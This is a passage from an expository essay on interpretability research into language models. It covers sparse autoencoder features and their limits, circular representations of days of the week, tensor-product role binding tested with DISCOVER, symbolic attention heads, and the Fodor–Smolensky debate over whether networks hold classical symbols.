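This leaves the rest of the profile alone, including any part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

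### The first results

Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer of 512 units, mainly using a dictionary of 4,096 features. One unit responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The features were more specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those that activated one feature. That share rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when it was strongly active.

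Removing the Arabic feature made the model less likely to predict Arabic characters where they belonged. Fixing features at high values made the model generate text that matched their labels. The autoencoder had no information about how features affect the output, so this agreement is good evidence that the model uses them. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated at 0.91 with that of the Arabic feature. Replacing the layer's real activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction.

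Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activity from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. When the researchers set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Another feature was active for computer functions that add numbers, including functions that did so only by calling another function. For a program that multiplied 1 by 2, setting this feature to five times its maximum made the model answer 3 instead of 2. The wrong answer is the sum of 1 and 2, which fits well with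 interpreting the feature as addition, though such extreme values never occur in normal use.

Setting a feature to 0 is less artificial, because most features are at 0 most of the time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used this test on the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The two features that most increased the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" responded to wanting to be alone and to sadness. They plausibly represent an intermediate step that would be hard to find by examining units. For 82% of a sample of features, no unit in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

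### Missing, split and absorbed features

These dictionaries were incomplete, though they explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They estimated that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would get its own feature only in a dictionary with about a billion working features. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a test on 10 million tokens.

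A sparse autoencoder could reconstruct activity more accurately and still find the wrong features. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) aims to keep the information a newly trained readout would need. Its formal guarantee does not ensure that the model's own later layers can use the reconstruction, or that each concept ends up in a few features.

Larger dictionaries also divide concepts more finely. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary split into two in the middle one and 11 in the largest. This resembles cutting a cluster tree at different heights. The splitting isn't necessarily a mistake, but it means the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chooses.

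Absorption is a more serious problem. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion". If their directions are perpendicular and both have a value of 1, they add 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single feature pointing halfway between them could reconstruct the same activity with a value of 1.41. Training therefore tends to build "starts with L" into the "lion" feature, and the general feature stays off for that word. A researcher who reads only the texts that activate the general feature will not notice that "lion" is missing. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries.

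### Different dictionaries from the same activity

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, and counted it as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. In a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of about 131,000 features. Many of the unshared features still had convincing labels. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

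A later study suggests that the differences matter less than these percentages imply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, under a looser test that compared only decoder directions. Removing features that nearly always reappeared harmed reconstruction and word prediction much more than removing four times as many features that almost never reappeared. The unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and word fragments.

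Taken together, however, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can describe every point on it, so features from two runs may span the same plane but point in different directions. In such cases the plane is a better candidate for what the model represents than either set of features. The usual quality scores would not have revealed this difference between runs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries can have similar scores without containing the same features.

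### Random networks and partly random dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues also trained a dictionary on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. This dictionary contained many features for single tokens and others they could not interpret, so they concluded that training had created richer structure than the text alone would provide.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on models with up to 6.9 billion weights. A language model described each feature, then tried to identify the tokens that activated it from that description. In many settings, features from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones. When the researchers instead replaced the numbers representing a word with new random ones each time the word appeared, the scores fell to around chance.

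Single-word features are easy to describe, and random layers can preserve word identity, as the probes on BERT also showed. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while each feature in the random models still responded mostly to a single word. A good average score therefore shows that the descriptions fit the features, but is weak evidence that training produced them.

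Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders could recover features known in advance. They built artificial 100-dimensional profiles, each combining about 20 of 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the top-k type recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. When every feature was equally common, the top-k type recovered 99.9%.

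On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with ones whose directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values:

| Test | Restricted dictionary | Ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

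These results cast more doubt on the tests than on the features as a whole. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It could still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature direction perpendicular to that starting point, so the dictionary could learn a good deal. But if such a dictionary passes the usual tests, passing them is not enough to show that an ordinary dictionary has found the model's own features.

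### Linear probes and newer methods

If a researcher already knows which property to look for, a linear probe is simpler, because it computes only one score for each profile, **w** · **x** + *b*. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on sparse features had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, even with few examples or unreliable labels. Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes detected harmful requests better than sparse features did, and their team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

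A probe can use any direction in activation space, while a classifier built on a few features can use only those in the dictionary. If the probe detects a property more accurately, this suggests that the dictionary lacks a clean feature for it. But a probe needs labels, so researchers cannot use it to discover a property that nobody has thought of, and it may find a direction that the model never uses. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for generating hypotheses than for detecting a known property.

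Some newer methods change what the dictionary has to reproduce. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input through sparse features, so it models a step of computation and not just a state. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoder features are easier to interpret than those of sparse autoencoders. Other methods try to make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues got more stable features, with nearly the same reconstruction quality, by pooling features from many runs and starting new dictionaries with the ones that reappeared most often.

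### Features that vary by degree

The best-tested features meet two of the conditions for a symbol, because they stand for something and the model uses them. It is harder to show that they are discrete. The encoder's cutoff or the top-k rule sets a feature to exactly 0 for most inputs, but the underlying activity may vary smoothly across the cutoff.

How strongly a feature is active matters, as well as whether it is active at all. The Arabic feature became steadily more specific as its activation rose. Templeton and colleagues suggest that strength may represent confidence, or that a feature may respond weakly to related ideas, as the bridge feature did to other San Francisco landmarks. They also consider interference from other features and errors in the dictionary as possible explanations. In the first two cases, the feature's content would be graded, more like a thermometer reading than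 a word.

### Days of the week on a circle

Some properties do not fit on a single direction at all. If the days of the week lay along a line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. A circle solves this by putting day *n* at

(cos(2π*n*/7), sin(2π*n*/7))

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a multi-dimensional feature as one that cannot be split either into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A sparse autoencoder tends to cover such a feature with many similar directions, so Engels and colleagues clustered the directions in its dictionary. In GPT-2 they found circles on which the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in the correct order. On the circle of days, moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day.

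They then tested whether models use the circles by asking questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. At the word naming the day, they changed the activity's position on the circle to that of another day and set the rest of the activity to its average. In early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the activity with that from a question about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only eight right, so a model can have a well-organised representation without being able to calculate with it.

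If the circle of days is continuous, Monday evening should lie between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shifted the position in the expected direction. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts but found that the space between days carried little meaning in the model. Times of day moved the position by at most 6.3°, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change in another direction, which separated late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

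Gupta and colleagues also moved the activity near the start of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. Activity in the later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. This step-like response is stronger evidence of discreteness than seven clusters would be, because clusters are expected when the words for the days are separate inputs, whereas the steps show that the model itself responds similarly to nearby states. Part of the pattern arose because the model tends to predict the names of days, but some remained after the researchers removed those names from the comparison.

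Statements of uncertainty, such as "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved the activity towards the centre of the circle rather than around it. A single state can thus combine a nearly discrete choice of day with a distance from the centre that varies by degree. However, there are only seven days to choose from, and Gupta and colleagues did not test a property that varies continuously, such as colour.

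### Models trained to use discrete codes

Another approach is to make the model's hidden states discrete. Tamkin (2023), in *Codebook Features*, added a bottleneck to each layer of a language model that forced each hidden state to be the sum of a few vectors, or codes, from a fixed list called a codebook. After further training, the model performed only modestly worse than the original. Activating the codes associated with a behaviour could produce that behaviour in generated text.

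The quantiser that Liu attached to a video model also produced discrete codes, but the video model never used them. In a codebook model, every later layer receives the codes, so the model does use them. This shows that a language model can work with discrete states, several of them active at once, with little loss in performance. It does not show that ordinary models have such states, because the designer imposed the discreteness.

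Recombining features is harder than separating them. McCoy and colleagues point out that adding up one vector for each word gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same total, so a model that distinguishes the sentences must also represent which word fills which role.

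## Testing for symbols bound to roles

A sum of word vectors does not record who did what to whom. If "cats" is (1, 0) and "dogs" is (0, 1), the two nouns contribute (1, 1) to both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats". Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of linking each item to its role. The problem also arises in arithmetic, since 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and in computer code, where the order of a function's inputs usually matters.

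A network could avoid the problem by using one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated one for "cats as object". With 1,000 nouns and ten roles, it would need 10,000 vectors, and learning about cats as subjects would not help it represent cats as objects. It would also fail the recombination test for symbols, because it would have no state for cats that appears in both roles.

### Tensor products

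In 1987 Smolensky proposed a code that uses the same vector for an item wherever it appears. Each item, or filler, has a vector **f**, and each position, or role, has a vector **r**. The tensor product **f** ⊗ **r** binds the two by multiplying every number in **f** by every number in **r**. The result is a matrix with a row for each number in **f** and a column for each number in **r**. McCoy and colleagues use a version that adds up these matrices and converts the total into a vector:

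code = *W*(Σ **f**ᵢ ⊗ **r**ᵢ) + **b**

Here *W* is a fixed set of weights and **b** is a constant vector.

Let the nouns have the same vectors as before, and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the two sentences now have different matrices (a slash separates the rows):

| Sentence | Subject pair | Object pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | [1 0 / 0 0] | [0 0 / 0 1] | [1 0 / 0 1] |
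| dogs chase cats | [0 0 / 1 0] | [0 1 / 0 0] | [0 1 / 1 0] |

A later layer can find the subject by multiplying the matrix by the subject's role vector. This gives (1, 0), or "cats", for one sentence and (0, 1), or "dogs", for the other. This step, called unbinding, is simple here because the role vectors are perpendicular. If the object role were (0.6, 0.8) instead, multiplying the first sentence's matrix by (1, 0) would give (1, 0.6), which is "cats" with some "dogs" mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) would give "cats" alone, because that vector's dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Unbinding can be exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. With more roles than dimensions, it can only be approximate.

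*W* usually mixes the numbers, so each unit's activity may depend on every word. A researcher who examined the units one at a time would see only mixed responses, even if a later layer could easily extract the roles.

### Replacing a network's code with a formula

Nobody designs ordinary networks to use tensor products. To find out whether training leads to them anyway, McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER:

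1. Take a trained network and record the vector it produces for each input.
2. Decide what the fillers and roles in the inputs are.
3. Train a tensor product model to produce vectors as close as possible to the recorded ones. It can adjust only the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and **b**.
4. For new inputs, feed this model's vectors to the rest of the network in place of the network's own.
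5. Count how often the network's entire output is correct.

They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. One part of each network encoded the list, and another part produced the output from that code. The fillers were the letters, and there were five candidate sets of roles. For the list Q M Z C, they are:

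| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last |
| Bidirectional | first, fourth from last | second, third from last | third, second from last | fourth, last |
| Neighbours | start and M | Q and Z | M and C | Z and end |
| Unordered | present | present | present | present |

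The bidirectional scheme worked well for all three tasks and all four network designs: a simple feedforward network, a recurrent network and two transformers. Average accuracy was above 99% for 11 of the 12 combinations of task and design, and 97.3% for the other.

Some of the other schemes fit poorly, which shows that a good fit is not automatic. For recurrent networks that reversed lists, right-to-left roles did nearly as well as bidirectional ones, but left-to-right roles did poorly. The neighbour scheme was always worse than the bidirectional one, although it had 729 roles instead of 21. The unordered scheme failed on all three tasks, but it did much better on networks that sorted letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order doesn't matter.

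### From letters to language models

A language model produces a vector for every token at every layer, but no single vector for the whole sentence. McCoy and colleagues guessed that the vector for the final full stop would summarise the sentence, because the model has processed all the words by then. They took these vectors from five layers of each of seven models, including Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words.

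For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right with both the real vectors and the formula's. For lists of three to five nouns, it usually reconstructed over 85% perfectly from the real vectors and did about as well with the formula's. For sentences with more varied grammar, bidirectional roles fitted much better than grammatical ones, even when the decoder had to produce a grammatical analysis instead of the sentence. The full stops therefore seem to store mainly word order.

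These results show what information the vectors contain and in what form, but a separate network did the decoding, so the models themselves may not use that information. The team therefore ran a harder test on GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model did arithmetic, solved syllogisms, predicted the output of short Python programs and changed the grammar of sentences, for example from active to passive. For every part of the input that varied between problems, the team replaced the model's vectors at all 25 layers with vectors computed from the formula, then let the model answer.

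The best roles combined a word's position with the position of the vector that contained it. In "The spy helped the clever poet", the vector for "clever" would contain "spy" in the role "subject noun, as seen from the object's adjective". With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks. Roles under which each vector contained only its own word did worse, which suggests that the vectors combine information about several words.

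The test measures whether the answers are correct, not whether they match the model's normal answers. The difference hardly matters when the model is nearly always right, but it was right on only 76% of the syllogisms. Another system with the same score could give a different answer on up to 48% of them. A good score on the syllogisms is therefore weaker evidence that the formula captures how the model behaves.

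### Moving a word to another role

If a code is a sum of bound pairs, a researcher can change one pair and leave the rest alone. For a word with filler vector **f**, the edit that moves it from one role to another is

new code = old code − *W*(**f** ⊗ **r**_old) + *W*(**f** ⊗ **r**_new)

This changes the model's own vector, so anything the formula doesn't capture stays in place. Unlike in activation patching, the change comes from the formula, not from the model's activity for another input.

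McCoy and colleagues tried 31 types of edit on GPT-OSS, with 100 examples of each. On average, 90.3% of the edits produced the intended answer. Changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", moving "polite" to the subject made the model respond as if the economists were polite. Moving a modifier this way worked 98% of the time for adjectives, 95.8% for relative clauses and 89.2% for prepositional phrases. Moving a relative clause could require one of its verbs to change from singular to plural, and the model made that change.

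Editing a word's vector was usually enough to replace that word with another. Moving a word to another role worked much less well without also editing the vectors of other words. Information about structure is therefore more spread out across the vectors than information about which words are present.

The edits might have moved words only to a different place in line, without affecting the grammar. To check, the team compared two changes:

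- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

Both move "popular" from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical roles differ. If only word order mattered, each sentence's edit should also work on the other. For prepositional phrases like these, the matching edit worked at least 94% of the time and the mismatched one at most 7%. The contrast was less clear for relative clauses, where mismatched edits worked up to 61% of the time. Word order probably accounts for part of the effect in those sentences.

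### Pairings the formula had not seen

None of this rules out a separate vector for every combination of word and role. In the example with cats and dogs, each of the four pairs has its own cell in the matrix, so *W* can assign it any vector, and the formula amounts to a lookup table. An edit that subtracts "cats as subject" and adds "cats as object" would work just as well with a table as with real binding.

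McCoy and colleagues confirmed this with a network they had built to have an unrelated random vector for each letter in each position. DISCOVER fitted it well, but when they left certain pairs out of DISCOVER's training, such as C in third place, the formula failed on lists that contained them. In the same test, the formula succeeded on a network they had built to use tensor products. The formula can work out the missing pairs only if the network reuses its letter and position vectors.

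They then repeated this test on the trained networks. For a list with *n* missing pairs, they assumed that even a lookup table could place all the familiar letters correctly and guess the order of the others, which would succeed with probability

1 / *n*!

With three missing pairs, the baseline is one chance in six. As the number of missing pairs grew, the formula scored well above the baseline for every combination of small network and task except one of the 12, the standard transformer that interleaved letters. It also beat the baseline for the full stops in all seven language models, apart from some of their first layers, and for every GPT-OSS task except arithmetic.

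These results depended on penalizing unnecessary dimensions in the formula, which makes a lookup table harder to build. In preliminary tests on examples with five missing pairs, accuracy for one layer of Gemma 3 was 0% without the penalty and 86% with it. The penalty can't supply the missing vectors, so this success is still good evidence of binding. But the failure without the penalty shows that the formula can fit familiar pairs well without finding the binding. In arithmetic with two missing pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 8% to 43%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. The team suggests that noise could cause such failures, but the model may also handle numbers less systematically.

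The missing pairs were new to the formula but not to the networks, which had trained on all kinds of combinations. The test therefore shows that the networks' codes are systematic, but not that the networks can handle combinations they were not trained on. In a 2020 study by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, networks trained on "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a systematic code only for the combinations in its training. A classical symbol system would not have this limitation.

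### What the analyst supplies

DISCOVER needs a person to propose the roles, and a good fit doesn't show that the network uses exactly those roles. A network that stored only left-to-right positions would also fit the bidirectional scheme, because the formula could ignore the extra information. McCoy and colleagues accept this, as they were asking whether any tensor product code fits and did not try to remove unnecessary roles. Several rival proposals for binding are also special cases of their formula, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a network uses.

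More roles give the formula more freedom, and the best scheme for GPT-OSS had the most roles in five of the six tasks. In the sixth, syllogisms, it had 1,772 roles and still beat a word-order scheme with 1,956. The comparison with the neighbour scheme also suggests that the number of roles is not the main reason for a good fit.

The edits are the best evidence against the view that the roles exist only in the analyst's description. If the network did not use the difference between subject and object, moving a word from one role to the other should not have produced the right new sentence. But the edits tested only selected roles, and the formula for code execution has 3,771 roles.

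The team favours limitivism, Smolensky's 1988 view that networks approach symbol systems without quite becoming them. The edits fit this view, since they usually worked but failed about one time in ten. The full-stop results also fit it. The decoder had trained only on GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors, yet for sentences with varied grammar it reconstructed 71% correctly from the model's vectors and 96% from the formula's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the decoder had learned to rely on a regular structure that appears cleanly in the formula's vectors but imperfectly in the model's.

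This is plausible, but the comparison favours the formula, which takes each word and position directly from the sentence and so can't lose any of them. The parts of the vector that hinder the decoder may also be useful to the model, for example in predicting what comes next. The team thinks deviations from the formula might help language models with the less regular side of language. If so, even a close approximation would leave out some of what makes these models good at language.

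### Attention heads that track variables

DISCOVER describes the structure of a network's vectors but not how the network processes them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated this processing in Llama 3 70B. They gave the model two groups of three words that followed the same pattern, either ABA (such as "lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"), and had it complete a third group. It was right 95% of the time. The words were random, so associations between particular words could not help.

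Yang and colleagues propose that three sets of attention heads do the work:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the last word of each complete group with the earlier two. They pass on the position of the match instead of the word itself, which marks the last word as an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use these marks to predict whether an A or a B should come next.
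- Retrieval heads, in the later layers, find the word that is the A or B of the unfinished group and output it.

The last step resembles unbinding, with A and B as the roles and the words as the fillers.

The team's main test used activation patching. Two of the inputs, shortened to one complete group each, might be "lamp river lamp, cloud spoon" and "river lamp lamp, spoon cloud". The right answer to both is "cloud", and the complete group in both ends in "lamp", but "lamp" is an A in the first input and a B in the second. Activation patching copies a head's output at the final "lamp" from the second input into the first. If the head carries the word "lamp", the answer should not change, but if it carries the mark "B", the model should lean towards "spoon", which neither input would normally produce. A few heads in the early layers had this effect, as did others in the middle layers when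 the team patched them at the end of the input.

This is a strong test because a general disruption would be unlikely to favour that particular wrong answer. The team also disabled the heads in order of their patching scores. The probability of the right answer soon fell to zero for each of the three types, whereas disabling the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when almost all of them were disabled. That control is weak because it uses the heads least likely to matter. Heads important for some other task would have made a better comparison.

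The marks are not completely abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs for different inputs and found them similar mainly when the words played the same role, but also somewhat similar when the words themselves were the same. They conclude that the model only approximates the proposed mechanism.

It is also hard to tell whether the heads represent variables at all. The last word is an A whenever the pattern is ABA and a B whenever it is ABB, so a head that seems to represent "this word is an A" might instead represent "the pattern is ABA". The symbolic induction heads were largely the same ones that produce function vectors, which summarize the task a model is doing (the heads' scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.82). A task with more patterns could separate these possibilities, because ABA and ABCA are different patterns that both end in an A.

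### What makes the variables emerge

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on a similar task, with one complete group in each input. They averaged a network's activity at the last word of that group over many ABA inputs, and did the same for ABB inputs. They then subtracted one average, added the other, and measured how often the answer switched to the one the opposite pattern requires, which they call the flip rate.

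For transformers the size of GPT-2 small, the flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What they varied | Less varied data | Flip rate | More varied data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | Close to 100% |
| Words that appeared only as an A or only as a B | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |
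| Patterns, with a 100-word vocabulary | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

The networks with 200 examples failed to learn the task. The other cases are more informative, because networks with low flip rates still gave the right answers to new inputs. When every word appeared in only one role, a network could learn which words were As and which were Bs. If the vocabulary was small, such a network failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles. Varied data make shortcuts like this less useful. The comparison of two patterns with ten is complicated because the ten patterns were also longer, with five words instead of three.

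Networks with small vocabularies often developed a high flip rate if training continued long after they had learned the task. The flip rate also depended on network size. With a 50-word vocabulary, a tiny transformer had a flip rate of 96% when it first mastered the task, while the standard one was still at 0%. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

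The design of the network mattered much less. Removing features of the transformer that might help with symbols left the flip rate at 90% or higher, and a plain feedforward network without attention reached 100% in all five runs. In another task, the network read a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to answer "tall", and both a transformer and a feedforward network also reached 100%.

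It is surprising that a plain feedforward network can do this, but it may also mean that a network can reach a high flip rate without a system of symbols. In the pattern task, the network needs only one reusable distinction between two patterns. The task with Alice and Bob is closer to real binding, because the network has to link each name to the word that follows it. Li and Webb do not establish how the feedforward network solves either task.

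Their transformers also reproduced only part of the mechanism in Llama, with symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, they appeared to keep the two words of the unfinished group in separate parts of activation space, then rotate these parts to put the right word where the output layer would read it. All their training data followed the patterns under study, so the results may not explain how such heads arise in a model that learns from ordinary text.

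### Whether the vectors have real parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask for more than a network that keeps track of roles. In a classical system, the physical parts of an expression and their arrangement must cause what the system does next. The system also needs a physical relation that joins the states for P and Q into the state for "P and Q", and it must use that relation at every level. In "(A and B) and C", the relation joins A to B, then joins the result to C.

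Smolensky replied that they had overlooked distributed representations, in which the parts of a tensor product are the vectors that add up to it. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that these vectors are not parts in the required sense and so cannot cause anything. In the example with cats and dogs, the network's units hold only the total, [1 0 / 0 1]. This is "cats as subject" plus "dogs as object", but it is also [0.5 0 / 0 0.5] added to itself, and the total doesn't determine which division is the right one. Fodor's *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued): Why Smolensky's Solution Still Doesn't Work* (1997) rejected Smolensky's claim that such vectors encode classical trees.

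The total alone does not determine the parts, but the rest of the network can. A later unit with a weight of 1 from the top left cell and 0 from the others responds to cats as subject, whatever the object is. The division into subject and object therefore matters to that unit, unlike a division into equal halves. The edits to GPT-OSS suggest that its later processing is selective in a similar way. Subtracting one bound pair and adding another usually changed the answer as the roles predicted, so these parts matter to the model's behaviour. This nearly meets the requirement that structure affect behaviour, but the parts are still not stored separately in the way that A is on the tape of a classical machine.

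It is debatable whether that difference matters. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, notes that models like Smolensky's were supposed to be non-classical, although the central claim for them is that networks can have a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it. Fodor and Pylyshyn use these same two properties to define a classical system. If a network has both, the remaining dispute is about how it stores the parts and whether an approximate version is enough.

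The evidence so far is weakest on nested structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn's machine can infer P from "P and Q" even if P is a long expression, because it treats P as a single part. Tensor products can in principle use a whole structure as a filler, but McCoy and colleagues tested only single items such as words, numbers and letters. To move the phrase "behind the tutor", they had to change the role of each word separately. Their results support binding between words and roles, but do not show that the model ever treats a phrase as one symbol.
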